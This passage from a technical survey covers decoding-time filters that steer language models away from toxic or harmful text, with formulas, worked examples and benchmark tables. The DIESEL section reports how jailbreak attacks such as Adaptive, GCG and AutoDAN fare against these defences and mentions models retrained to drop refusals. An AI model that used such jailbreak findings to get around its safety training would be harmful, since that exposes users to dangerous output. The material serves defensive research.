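The formula's main weakness is that it uses the difference between the probabilities rather than their ratio. If the prefix makes a slur ten times as likely, but only from 0.001 to 0.01, then λ = 10 reduces its weight by just 9 percent. Reducing it by more than half takes a λ of about 100, which would also sharply reduce the weight of common words on slight evidence. The method also assumes that the model can recognise the behaviour from its description. Schick and colleagues found that language models can do this to a considerable degree,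 but did not claim that the method eliminates biased text.

### Staying among plausible tokens

In DExperts, the ratio of expert to anti-expert probability has no upper limit, so the filter can give rare tokens far too much weight. Suppose the unfiltered model gives "thanks" a probability of 0.0001 after "The payment failed because", the expert gives it 0.005 and the anti-expert 0.00005. The ratio is 100, so at α = 2 the filter multiplies the token's weight by 10,000. The filtered model would then continue with "thanks" about one time in five.

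Liu and colleagues avoid this by applying top-p truncation to the unfiltered model's probabilities before they add the experts' contribution, so no score can bring back a token that truncation removed. The token the filter favours will then usually fit the context, because the unfiltered probabilities reflect the sentence's grammar, its subject and everything earlier in the conversation, whereas the scores mostly reflect tone.

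SWAI's limit of 100 candidates is looser. After "Thank", the model may give "you" a probability of 0.99 and spread the rest over tokens that hardly fit. The bias is too small to disrupt the sentence here. Even if every token except "you" received the extra 1.5, the probability of "you" would only fall to about 0.96.

With this restriction, the filter can't choose a good word that isn't among the model's candidates. Liu and colleagues set p to 0.9 in their experiments, which would leave only "you" and "our" in the shop's example. If the model had given "you" a probability of 0.95, "you" would be the only candidate left, and changing α would have no effect.

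### Measuring where the text stands

Two more recent methods append each candidate token to the text and score the result. Both use embeddings, the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent a text. Texts with similar content tend to have similar embeddings.

Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, use the embeddings of the same model that writes the text. Their method, SASA, starts from two million online comments with toxicity labels. It computes the average embedding of the non-toxic comments, μ₁, that of the toxic ones, μ₂, and a matrix Σ that describes how the embeddings spread around these averages. From these it derives a flat boundary between the two groups:

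w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₂)/2 and b = (μ₁ + μ₂)/2.

For a candidate x, let g(x) be the embedding of the text with x appended. Its signed distance from the boundary is

m(x) = w · (g(x) − b) / ‖w‖,

which is positive on the non-toxic side. A softmax over the candidates turns these distances into π(x), and the filter sets

z′(x) = z(x) + β π(x).

Ko and colleagues prove that, for a given β, this formula best balances a high average π against staying close to the unfiltered probabilities. The proof covers a single step and does not establish that a series of such steps produces the best text, since that depends on how the text is likely to continue.

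β can be as large as 500 because π(x) is small. At β = 500, a difference of 0.01 in π(x) adds 5 to a token's logit and multiplies its weight by about 148. In one published example, the unfiltered model gives "and" a probability of 0.58 and "even" 0.04. After the adjustment, "even" has a probability of 0.99 and "and" is close to zero.

The main comparison was with RAD, a 2023 method that uses a separately trained model to score the text so far. The prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of sentence openings from the web, and from two other test sets, BOLD and AttaQ. The table gives average maximum toxicity, the worst classifier score among 25 continuations of a prompt, averaged over all prompts. Both filters use β = 500, and perplexity is in parentheses where Ko and colleagues include it in their tables.

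| Model and prompts | Unfiltered | RAD | SASA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, harmless | 0.327 (6.6) | 0.114 (10.1) | 0.083 (12.1) |
| Llama 2 7B, harmless | 0.323 (5.1) | 0.143 (6.4) | 0.101 (7.6) |
| Llama 2 7B, challenging | 0.870 (5.3) | 0.481 (7.3) | 0.426 (7.2) |
| Llama 2 7B, BOLD | 0.214 | 0.050 | 0.023 |
| Llama 2 7B, AttaQ | 0.468 | 0.264 | 0.142 |

SASA reaches lower toxicity in every row, but its perplexity is higher on harmless prompts. The challenging prompts are openings that reliably lead models to write something toxic, and SASA still produced at least one toxic continuation for 45 percent of them. It did better with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a model further trained to follow instructions. On the same kind of prompts, average maximum toxicity fell from 0.727 to 0.234. Ko and colleagues suggest that such a model's embeddings separate toxic from non-toxic text more clearly.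 SASA depends on that separation, so it should work less well in small models. It adds fairly little running time. A run that took 2.9 hours with unfiltered Llama 2 took 3.1 hours with SASA and 5.6 with RAD.

Some failures involve set phrases. One prompt is a complaint about automated voices that "don't give a", and SASA completes it with the usual swear word, since little else is plausible there. In another, a musician apologises for having been a "total", and the filtered model supplies an insult. The toxicity classifier flagged this sentence, but the musician is insulting himself in an apology, and Ko and colleagues call it debatable whether the sentence is toxic.

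I find one of the supposed successes more troubling. The speaker in the prompt threatens to "destroy" a woman, and the prompt ends partway through a second threat, to "treat her like". The unfiltered model continues with more abuse. With SASA, the model continues with "she deserves", which removes the abusive words but leaves the threat intact.

### Listing unwanted ideas

SASA needs a large set of labelled comments, and a shop is unlikely to have one for replies that blame customers. Ganon, Zolfi and colleagues (2025), in *DIESEL*, replace the labels with a list of short descriptions of unwanted content, such as "hate speech" or "fraud". A separate embedding model with about 24 million parameters converts each description into an embedding. At every step it does the same for the reply so far with each of the model's five most likely tokens appended. The safety score of a candidate is

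γ(x) = 1 − (highest similarity between the reply with x and any listed concept),

where similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. DIESEL then picks the candidate with the highest value of

S(x) = p(x) + α d γ(x),

where d is the gap between the highest and lowest γ among the five. If even the safest candidate has a γ below 0.6, the program stops and returns a refusal.

Because d appears as a factor, the safest candidate gains α d² over the least safe one. At the published setting of α = 15, a safety gap of 0.1 adds 0.15 and a gap of 0.2 adds 0.60. In the shop's sentence, "you" leads "our" by 0.50, so the filter would switch to "our" only if the safety gap were more than about 0.18. A single token changes the embedding of a long reply less than that of a short one, so DIESEL should intervene mostly near the beginning of a reply, where a change of direction also helps most.

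In one published example, a jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training) led Mistral 7B to begin describing a website that promotes racism. With DIESEL, the model instead described a website that "promotes unity and respect for all".

Ganon and colleagues tested DIESEL against four kinds of jailbreak on harmful requests from the AdvBench collection, using Meta's safety classifier Llama Guard 3 to evaluate the responses. The strongest attack, Adaptive, succeeded in 93 percent of attempts on Llama 3 8B, 88 percent on Mistral 7B and 91 percent on Vicuna 7B. DIESEL reduced these rates to 22, 24 and 35 percent, while every other defence in the comparison left them at 78 percent or higher. DIESEL did worse than a simple perplexity filter against GCG attacks, which append a string of gibberish to the request. The filter, which rejects prompts with unusually high perplexity,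 stopped all of them, while DIESEL let through 5 percent on Llama 3, 20 percent on Mistral and 40 percent on Vicuna.

The DIESEL paper also reports tests on models that other developers had retrained to drop their refusals, using about 400 harmful prompts from the BeaverTails dataset. In the five most common categories of harm, unprotected Llama 3 always gave an unsafe answer. With DIESEL, 24 to 52 percent of answers were still unsafe, depending on the category. Putting one example of a refusal in the prompt worked nearly as well, leaving 31 to 61 percent of answers unsafe, but it did little against most of the jailbreaks.

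Unlike a word ban, a list of concepts can work across languages. An English list reduced unsafe answers to prompts in Arabic, French, Hindi, Russian, Serbian and Spanish. How well a list works depends heavily on its phrasing. The Adaptive attack succeeded 74 percent of the time against a list of 14 category titles such as "violent crimes". Its success rate fell to 55 percent when each title had a full description, and to 32 percent when the descriptions were cut into 95 short fragments.

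DIESEL compares the reply with its list of unwanted concepts but ignores the user's question, so "Yes, go ahead" gets the same score whatever the user has asked permission to do. Ganon and colleagues expect it to handle misinformation poorly, because a false statement can closely resemble a true one. In a test unrelated to safety, they asked Llama 3 for horror stories and listed concepts such as "blood", "ghost" and "dark". A language model acting as judge found less horror in only 38 percent of the stories.

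DIESEL can't take back a token, so some replies are left with an opening they can't sensibly finish. Asked how to make a bomb, Vicuna offered instructions for building a time machine from household items. Llama 3 offered to explain how to commit "a secure and ethical version of your request". For one request for help with a cyberattack, Ganon and colleagues print identical openings for the filtered and unfiltered replies.

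### Strength and fluency

Each of these methods has a setting that trades control against text quality. For SWAI, An and colleagues tried four sizes of bias on the reading-level task. Accuracy was 65 percent with a bias of 1.0, peaked at 84.5 percent with 1.5, and then fell, because a stronger bias pushed the model toward words typical of the level but wrong for the sentence. The headline result therefore comes from the best setting found on the same task, and a new user who has to guess the setting may do worse. The same caution applies to DIESEL's results against the AutoDAN jailbreak, because Ganon and colleagues also used that jailbreak to choose their settings.

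Increasing β in SASA soon yields smaller reductions in toxicity. On the challenging prompts with Llama 2, raising β from 10 to 100 lowered average maximum toxicity from 0.829 to 0.528 and raised perplexity from 5.7 to 7.0. Raising β further to 500 lowered toxicity by only another 0.10. Ko and colleagues then added a ban on 403 offensive words, which cut toxicity from 0.426 to 0.178 but raised perplexity from 7.2 to 19.7, a far larger increase than any value of β had caused.

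Strength settings such as λ and β aren't comparable across methods, so a fair comparison has to hold either toxicity or fluency fixed. With GPT-2 Large on the challenging prompts, self-debiasing at λ = 100 and SASA at β = 500 had nearly the same toxicity (0.263 and 0.267), but perplexity was 23.5 for self-debiasing and 15.4 for SASA. RAD had a lower perplexity of 10.3 but a higher toxicity of 0.383. Which method an operator should prefer depends on how much an awkward sentence matters compared with an offensive one.

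Filtering can make an answer worse without making its prose awkward, and perplexity doesn't measure that kind of damage. Ganon and colleagues had answers to ordinary prompts rated on a five-point scale. For Vicuna, DIESEL left clarity and factual accuracy almost unchanged but lowered the helpfulness rating from 4.01 to 3.42.

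## Judging a token by how the text is likely to continue

The phrase "The payment failed because you" contains nothing rude, so a tone or toxicity score gives little reason to reject it, even if most replies that begin this way go on to blame the customer. A filter could avoid the accusation before any accusing word appears if it used the value of each prefix, which is the probability that the prefix leads to an acceptable text. Using these values takes only a short formula, but estimating them is much harder.

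### The ideal probability of the next token

Let s be the text so far, x a candidate for the next token and a the event that the finished text is acceptable. The shop wants its model to write as it normally does, but only acceptable replies, so the probability of x should be P(x | s, a). By Bayes' rule,

P(x | s, a) = P(x | s) × P(a | s, x) / P(a | s).

The first factor is the unfiltered model's probability, p(x). The second is V(s, x), the value of the prefix once x has been added. The denominator is V(s), the value of the prefix as it stands. It is the same for every candidate, so it only makes the probabilities sum to one:

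p′(x) = p(x) × V(s, x) / V(s).

Suppose the values after "The payment failed because you" are 0.2 for "entered", 0.1 for "forgot", 0.1 for "failed" and 0.9 for "may". "Entered" gets 0.2 because one in five replies that continue from it go on to clear the customer of blame. Multiplying each value by the model's probability for that token gives 0.08, 0.03, 0.02 and 0.09. These products add up to 0.22, which is V(s), the share of replies from this point that would end acceptably without a filter. Dividing each product by 0.22 gives new probabilities of about 0.36, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.41.

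"May" now has the highest probability, and "entered" keeps most of its probability because the model chooses it so often that the acceptable fifth of its continuations still includes many replies. If the filter did this at every step with exact values, every finished reply would be acceptable, since a token that makes a violation certain has a value of zero. The acceptable replies would also keep the relative frequencies they have in the unfiltered model. No other filter that satisfies the constraint changes the model's writing less.

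The trouble is that the exact value is a sum over every possible continuation y:

V(s, x) = Σ P(y | s, x) × P(a | s, x, y).

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and 20 tokens still to write, there are about 10⁹⁴ possible continuations, too many to check. The shop could instead have the model finish the reply many times and count the acceptable completions. If the true share of acceptable completions is 0.1, a hundred completions estimate it with a standard error of 0.03. Comparing four candidate tokens this way, with 30 tokens per completion, requires generating 12,000 tokens to choose one.

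### Training a classifier on unfinished texts

Learning the value from examples takes less computation. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) starts with finished texts labelled for an attribute such as formality and gives every prefix of a text the label of the whole text. A classifier trained on these prefixes learns to predict whether the finished text will have the attribute. If 22 percent of the training replies that begin "The payment failed because you" are acceptable, a classifier that fits its data well will output about 0.22 for that prefix. At each decoding step, FUDGE appends each of the 200 most likely tokens to the current text, multiplies the model's probability for that token by the classifier's output for the extended text, and rescales the results to sum to 1.

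One test required GPT-2 Medium to complete rhyming couplets in lines of exactly ten syllables. In a line that had to rhyme with "fear", the filtered model could have used "clear" after seven syllables, but it wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on the tenth syllable. The filtered model met all the requirements for 44 percent of 154 opening lines from Shakespeare's sonnets, compared with 21 percent for a model trained further on the task and none for the unfiltered one.

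Controlling formality is closer to what a shop would want from a filter, but the results are more modest. Yang and Klein translated informal Spanish conversations into English, and FUDGE raised the average formality score from 0.45 to 0.51 with one translation model and from 0.41 to 0.48 with another. BLEU, a measure of translation quality, did not fall. A separate model that rewrote the finished translations raised formality to at least 0.96, but BLEU dropped by more than half because the rewriting lost much of the meaning.

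A prefix's value also depends on which model will continue it. If the shop trains its classifier on replies written by its staff, the classifier learns how often people recover from "because you", and the model may recover less often. Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, prove that under certain conditions FUDGE's training method targets the right values if the model itself wrote the training texts. They also offer an alternative, CD-Q, which can learn from texts written by others. The value of a prefix equals the average value of its one-token extensions, weighted by the model's probabilities, just as the four products above add up to 0.22. CD-Q trains the scorer to make each prefix's score match that average and uses the real label only where a text ends.

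This worked well for making replies longer, but adjusting one token at a time did little to make them more helpful and harmless. Given two responses, the scorers picked the one people preferred only 63 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent and the scoring model that supplied their training labels reached 71 percent. Mudgal and colleagues suspect that noisy training data was the cause. They got better results when the program drew several continuations of up to 32 tokens and kept the one with the highest score, although drawing several complete replies and keeping the best still worked better.

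*ARGS* (Khanov, Burapacheep and Li, 2024) skips the training on prefixes and uses an ordinary reward model, which is trained on pairs of finished responses to give the one people preferred a higher score. For each of the k most likely tokens, ARGS adds w times the reward of the text so far, including that token, to the language model's own score. It then picks the token with the highest total or samples from the totals. With k = 10 and w = 1.5, this raised the average reward of LLaMA 7B's responses by 19.56 percent over greedy decoding. Some gain was to be expected, because the same reward model steered the text and graded it. Raising w further eventually lowered the reward. GPT-4, used as an independent judge, rated the ARGS response at least as good as the greedy one in 64 percent of comparisons.

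Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on finished responses can give arbitrary scores to unfinished ones. For example, it could fit its training data perfectly while giving zero to every prefix and a meaningful score only to the complete text. ARGS would then follow the unfiltered model until the last token. Their remedy, which is essentially FUDGE's, is to cut both responses in a pair to the same length and train the reward model to prefer the beginning of the better one. In their tests, this outperformed both ARGS and controlled decoding.

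### Adding up the futures of a simpler model

The sum over continuations is infeasible to compute for a large language model but manageable for a much simpler one. In *TRACE Back from the Future*, Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) train a hidden Markov model to imitate the language model. A hidden Markov model moves through a sequence of unobserved states, each of which depends only on the one before it and produces one token. TRACE still takes p(x) from the language model and uses the hidden Markov model only to estimate V(s, x).

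The classifier has to be simple as well. It gives every token in the vocabulary a weight w between 0 and 1, and the probability that a text is acceptable is the product of the weights of its tokens. Let m(h) be the average weight of the tokens that state h produces, and let F(k, h) be the expected product of the weights of the next k tokens, starting from state h. Then F(0, h) = 1, and

F(k, h) = Σ P(h′ | h) × m(h′) × F(k − 1, h′),

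where the sum runs over every possible next state h′.

Suppose the shop's hidden Markov model has only two states, "accusing" with an average weight of 0.7 and "neutral" with an average weight of 1. The next state is accusing with probability 0.8 after an accusing state and 0.1 after a neutral one. With one token left, the expected weight is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.76 from the accusing state and 0.1 × 0.7 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.97 from the neutral one. With two tokens left, it is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.76 + 0.2 × 1 × 0.97 = 0.62 from the accusing state and, by the same calculation, 0.93 from the neutral one. Each additional token multiplies the number of possible texts by the size of the vocabulary but adds only one more round of these sums.

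The program computes this table once and reuses it for every reply. During generation, it calculates how likely each hidden state is after each candidate token, uses those probabilities to average the table's entries, and multiplies the result by the weights of the tokens already in the text.

TRACE reduced toxicity sharply on RealToxicityPrompts. The third column gives the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

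| Model and filter | Average maximum toxicity | Prompts with a toxic continuation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large, unfiltered | 0.385 | 25.4% | 25.6 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE | 0.187 | 2.6% | 27.5 |
| GPT-2 Large, TRACE with sharpened values | 0.163 | 1.6% | 29.8 |
| Gemma 2B, unfiltered | 0.359 | 23% | 15.8 |
| Gemma 2B, TRACE | 0.189 | 2% | 17.7 |

Sharpening pushes high and low estimates further apart before the filter uses them. TRACE takes about 1.1 times as long per token as the unfiltered model, while GeDi and DExperts take two to three times as long, according to Weng and colleagues. Once the hidden Markov model exists, fitting a classifier for a new attribute takes about ten seconds.

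TRACE's margin over older filters is less certain than it appears in Weng and colleagues' table, because they took most of the older results from earlier papers. In their own test, unfiltered GPT-2 Large produced toxic text for 25 percent of prompts, but Liu and colleagues had measured 52 percent in 2021. The table still uses Liu and colleagues' figure of 13 percent for DExperts. Relative to the unfiltered rate in its own test, DExperts therefore cut toxic output to a quarter and TRACE cut it to a tenth. TRACE still looks better, but not by the factor of five shown in the table.

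TRACE's calculations are exact only for the simplified model and classifier. Weng and colleagues acknowledge that toxicity can't be fully expressed as a product of token weights, and blame would probably fit that form even less well. The weights, like SWAI's scores, don't depend on context, so TRACE can calculate that accusing words are likely to follow but can't detect an accusation made of individually harmless words.

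### Exponential reweighting or a threshold

An operator who has an estimate of the value still has to decide how to use it. FUDGE and TRACE apply Bayes' rule directly. Controlled decoding uses exponential reweighting instead:

p′(x) ∝ p(x) × exp(λ V(s, x)).

Mudgal and colleagues prove that this, like SASA's formula, strikes the best balance at a single step, in this case between a high average value and closeness to the unfiltered probabilities. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log(q(x)/p(x)), which is zero when q and p are identical and grows as they become more different.

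A third option is to mask every token whose value is below a threshold c. This is value-filtered decoding, proposed by Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*. Einbinder presented it in July 2026 at the WiML Symposium, an affinity event at the ICML machine-learning conference. For the shop's sentence, the three rules give:

| Next token | Unfiltered | Value | Bayes' rule | Exponential, λ = 2 | Threshold, c = 0.5 |
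|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| entered | 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0 |
| forgot | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0 |
| failed | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0 |
| may | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 1 |

Exponential reweighting leaves some weight even on a token with a value of zero, and at λ = 2 it raises the odds of one token over another by a factor of at most 7.4. It also changes the probabilities at almost every step, including harmless ones. If two good continuations have values of 0.95 and 0.85, it shifts the odds between them by 22 percent at λ = 2, while a threshold of 0.5 leaves those odds unchanged.

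The threshold's weakness is that it ignores differences between the tokens that pass. At c = 0.15, both "entered" and "may" pass, and their probabilities become 0.80 and 0.20. The shop got the same probabilities by banning "forgot" and "failed", and "entered" still leads to an accusation four times out of five.

Errors in the estimates affect the two rules differently. Suppose the estimate for "entered" is 0.1 too high and the one for "may" is 0.1 too low. Exponential reweighting at λ = 2 then gives "entered" 0.40 and "may" 0.27, although the two should be equal. The threshold of 0.5 gives the same result as before, because no estimate has crossed it. But if the true value of "may" had been 0.55, the same error would have lowered its estimate to 0.45 and removed the word. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the threshold is the more robust rule only when few tokens have values close to it.

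Small errors can also build up over a long text. If a filter gives an evasive style of reply 5 percent too much weight at each of 100 steps, that style can end up with about 130 times its proper weight. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) describes how seemingly harmless errors can make standard decoding methods fail badly. It proposes an algorithm called VGB, which sometimes steps back to a shorter prefix, with a probability that depends on the estimated values and the language model. The paper proves that this makes generation more robust to such errors. Unlike the backtracking used for banned phrases, VGB can step back even when no banned phrase has appeared.

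### How value-filtered decoding works

At each step, Einbinder and colleagues look for the distribution q that solves this problem:

minimise KL(q‖p), subject to q(x) = 0 whenever V(s, x) < c.

Let Z be the total probability of the tokens that pass. For any permitted distribution q, the divergence of q from p equals log(1/Z) plus the divergence of q from the masked and rescaled distribution. The second term is zero only when q is the masked and rescaled distribution, so that distribution alone minimizes the divergence from p. In the shop's example, Z is 0.10, so the minimum divergence is log 10, or about 2.3.

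Exponential reweighting solves a looser version of the problem, in which only the average value of the next token has to reach c. λ would have to be about 2.7 for the average to reach 0.5 in the shop's sentence. "May" would then have a probability of 0.47, and more than half the probability would remain on tokens that usually lead to blame.

Einbinder and colleagues estimate the value with a probe, a small neural network that reads the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes internally for the text so far. For Mistral 7B, that list has 4,096 entries. They trained the probe on 16 or 24 responses to each of 5,000 prompts. Another language model labelled each complete response safe or unsafe, and, as in FUDGE, every position in a response received that response's label.

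The program then generates each token as follows.

1. It draws a candidate from the unfiltered model's probabilities.
2. The probe estimates the value of the text with that candidate appended.
3. If the estimate is at least c, the program keeps the candidate.
4. Otherwise it draws more candidates, up to a total of K, and keeps the first that passes.
5. If none passes, it keeps the candidate with the highest estimate.

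Drawing until a token passes gives the same probabilities as masking and rescaling, but the probe doesn't have to score the whole vocabulary. The fallback in the last step can let through a token below the threshold. In the shop's example, "may" comes up in one draw in ten, so with the published setting of K = 40 the program would miss it about 1.5 percent of the time and most likely continue with "entered". In the experiments, fallback rates stayed below 10 percent except at the most aggressive setting on one dataset, where they reached about 70 percent.

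### The safety guarantee

When the values are exact, filtering never makes an acceptable ending less likely. Einbinder and colleagues prove this by working backwards from the end of the text. Every prefix the filter reaches has a value of at least c, and that value is an average over the possible next tokens. Removing tokens with values below c can only raise this average. It follows that, with filtering, the probability of an acceptable ending from any such prefix is at least c.

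Exact values would guarantee more than that. A complete text has a value of either 0 or 1, so any threshold above zero would block the token that completes an unacceptable text. The choice of c would affect only how early the filter intervenes. At c = 0.5, it would mask "you" after "The payment failed because", since adding that word gives a text with a value of 0.22, and the model would continue with "our" or "the" instead. With a very low threshold, the filter might let the model write "you entered the wrong" and then have to restrict it to acceptable ways of finishing.

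Neither guarantee holds when the probe makes mistakes, as real probes do. The probes in these experiments classified 91 to 95 percent of responses correctly at each stage, but always answering "safe" would have been correct for 79 to 86 percent. During the first quarter of each BeaverTails response, the probe flagged only 53 percent of those that turned out unsafe. Whether the filter improves safety in practice therefore has to be tested experimentally.

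### A limit on unnecessary interventions

The more distinctive result concerns unnecessary interventions, the changes a filter makes to texts that would have been acceptable without it. With exact values, the filter changes such a text only if its value drops below c at some point on the way to an acceptable ending. Let p now stand for the probability that the unfiltered model responds acceptably to a given prompt. Einbinder and colleagues prove that, among acceptable texts, the share whose value ever drops below c is at most

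c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p,

averaged over prompts. For c = 0.3 and p = 0.9, this is 0.3/0.7 × 0.1/0.9, or about 4.8 percent.

The proof tracks the ratio

R = (1 − V)/V × p/(1 − p),

where V is the value of the text so far. By Bayes' rule, R measures how much more probable this beginning is among texts that end badly than among texts that end well. It equals 1 before the model has written anything, and among texts that end well its expected value stays at 1 from each step to the next. A quantity that behaves this way and is never negative can reach a level L in at most 1/L of cases, a result known as Ville's inequality. For V to drop below 0.3 when p is 0.9, R has to exceed 0.7/0.3 × 0.9/0.1 = 21, which can happen in at most one acceptable text out of 21.

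The average over prompts covers only acceptable texts, so prompts that produce more of them get more weight. The average of (1 − p)/p therefore reduces to (1 − P)/P, where P is the overall share of acceptable responses. If 84 percent of a model's responses are acceptable, the bound for c = 0.3 is about 8.2 percent.

The bound is useful only for a model whose replies are already acceptable most of the time. If the shop's prefix counted as a prompt, p would be 0.22, and at c = 0.5 the formula would give a bound of about 355 percent, which rules out nothing. The threshold would actually block 59 percent of the acceptable replies that follow that prefix, all those that continue with "entered", "forgot" or "failed".

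The proof also assumes that the values are exact. If a probe consistently underestimates the value by 0.2, a threshold of 0.3 acts like one of 0.5, and the filter changes far more acceptable texts than the formula allows. Errors this large are realistic. In tests by Einbinder and colleagues, the average gap between the probes' estimates and the observed frequencies ranged from 0.13 to 0.20.

They therefore set the threshold by calibration. The operator chooses α, the largest tolerable rate of unnecessary intervention, collects new responses from the unfiltered model and keeps the n acceptable ones. For each response, the program records the lowest value the probe estimated at any point. It then chooses the highest threshold for which the share of these minimums below it is no more than

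(⌊(n + 1)α⌋ − 1)/n,

where the brackets mean rounding down. With 999 acceptable responses and α = 0.05, at most 49 may fall below the threshold.

This guarantee holds however inaccurate the probe is, provided that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts. But it doesn't ensure that the filter will catch any bad responses. A poor probe gives some good responses very low scores, so calibration has to set the threshold so low that many bad responses also pass.

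### What the experiments found

Einbinder and colleagues tested the method on three collections of prompts, many of them requests for harmful help. They gave competing methods the same probe, so any difference comes from how each method uses the probe's estimates. The table shows the share of responses that a judging model labelled harmless, with no artificial noise added to the estimates. The standard errors for the two filters are between 1.7 and 2.9 percentage points.

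| Dataset | Unfiltered | Controlled decoding | Value-filtered decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84.0% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76.0% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86.0% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The comparison is less even than it looks because controlled decoding ran at λ = 0.2, the weakest of the five settings tested elsewhere in the paper. At that strength it can change the odds between two tokens by at most 22 percent. Value-filtered decoding ran at α = 0.45, 0.85 and 0.65 on the three datasets respectively, so on PKU-SafeRLHF its calibration allowed it to change up to 85 percent of the acceptable responses. Einbinder and colleagues chose these settings because they imply similar values of c. Their curves over the full range of settings are better evidence, and they show that value-filtered decoding stays closer to the unfiltered model's responses at a given level of safety.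 It balanced safety and helpfulness about as well as the other methods or somewhat better on two datasets, but had no advantage on PKU-SafeRLHF.

They also added random noise to the probe's estimates. Value-filtered decoding remained ahead in 14 of 15 comparisons, mostly because it started ahead. On PKU-SafeRLHF, its share of harmless responses fell from 93.5 to 87.5 percent at the highest noise level, while controlled decoding began and ended at 79.5 percent. Bad estimates do little damage when the filter is as weak as λ = 0.2.

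Results at different values of α on HH-RLHF show what the safety gain costs:

| α | Harmless | Helpful | Identical to the unfiltered response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83.0% | 50.0% | 83.2% |
| 0.25 | 89.5% | 47.5% | 63.6% |
| 0.45 | 93.5% | 45.0% | 44.2% |
| 0.65 | 96.0% | 43.0% | 31.4% |
| 0.85 | 96.0% | 42.0% | 12.8% |

The decline in helpfulness is partly intended, because the judge was instructed to count compliance with a harmful request as helpful. The more serious problem is in the first row, where responses were no safer than without a filter when unnecessary interventions were limited to 5 percent. The same was true on BeaverTails. Yet the filter changed about 17 percent of the HH-RLHF responses at this setting. If unnecessary interventions stayed within the limit, most of those responses would otherwise have ended badly, and many apparently still did.

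Some of the published examples show that changing one word can redirect the whole response. When asked for tips for an aspiring jewel thief, the unfiltered model offered "some advice" and went on to discuss planning a theft. The filter replaced "advice" with "tips", and the response became an introduction to jewellery appraisal and collecting. In another case, the unfiltered model refused to discuss making Molotov cocktails and suggested reading about their history. The filtered response began with the same refusal but diverged at a single word, then started to describe how Molotov cocktails are made.

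## How step-by-step filtering distorts a text and how sampling can correct it

At each step, locally constrained decoding masks only the tokens that would immediately break a rule. This ensures that the finished text obeys the rule unless decoding reaches a dead end. However, it does not preserve the model's relative probabilities for acceptable texts, because it ignores how likely each opening is to lead to an acceptable text.

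Suppose the shop's model opens a reply with "You should have" 90 percent of the time and with "We're sorry" 10 percent of the time. Only 1 percent of the replies that begin with "You should have" avoid blaming the customer, for example by continuing with "received a refund by now". Of the replies that begin with "We're sorry", 90 percent avoid it. Even a mask that blocks every prefix that can't lead to an acceptable reply allows both openings.

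| Opening | Unfiltered | Acceptable endings | Step-by-step masking | Correct conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You should have | 0.90 | 1% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| We're sorry | 0.10 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.91 |

Correct conditioning applies Bayes' rule to the opening. Acceptable replies that open with "You should have" make up 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 of everything the model writes, and acceptable replies that open with "We're sorry" make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Dividing each by their sum, 0.099, gives the last column. Masking instead picks "You should have" nine times out of ten, then forces the reply into one of the rare acceptable endings for that opening. Many customers would read that they should have received a refund, whether or not the shop had sent one.

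The same thing can happen when the model has no preference. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that writes five binary digits at random under a rule that allows only 00000 and strings beginning with 1. There are 17 legal strings, so each should have a probability of 1/17. Masking gives 00000 a probability of 1/2, because the model writes 0 first half the time and 00000 is the only legal string that begins with 0.

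### Dead ends

In *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) had a model continue "The Fed says" without using any word longer than five letters. With masking, one continuation reached "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg" and broke off in an ellipsis. The mask allowed "mortg" because it has five letters, but then blocked every token that would have added a sixth. The problem began before "mortg", since few words other than "mortgage" are likely after "30-yr fixed". Other continuations got stuck at "infl" and "meet".

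Searching for the most probable text that the filter allows is not a good remedy. When Lew and colleagues searched widely, they got "The Fed says no". The model gave that ending a probability of only about 8 in a million, but each longer ending was even less probable, because the total probability of a long answer is split among a huge number of possible endings.

Step-by-step filtering can still produce output that violates a required data format. A model writing JSON can keep opening brackets, each one legal, until it runs out of tokens to close them. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, limited outputs to 128 tokens and found that a sampler based on step-by-step masking satisfied the JSON format only about 95 percent of the time.

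### The probability left after masking

A low Z, the total probability that the unfiltered model gives to the allowed tokens at one step, is a warning sign of a dead end. If the filter forbids every token that continues the word after "mortg", and the model gives those tokens a total probability of 0.999, then Z is 0.001. Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling*, prefer Z to the probability of the text so far for spotting dead ends. When many good continuations exist, each may be improbable, but their total probability is still high.

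Because masking divides every allowed token's probability by Z, the KL divergence from the unfiltered model at that step is −log Z, as in value-filtered decoding. It is 0.69 when Z is 0.5 and 6.9 when Z is 0.001. Over a whole text, the divisions multiply:

masked probability of a text = unfiltered probability / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Zₙ).

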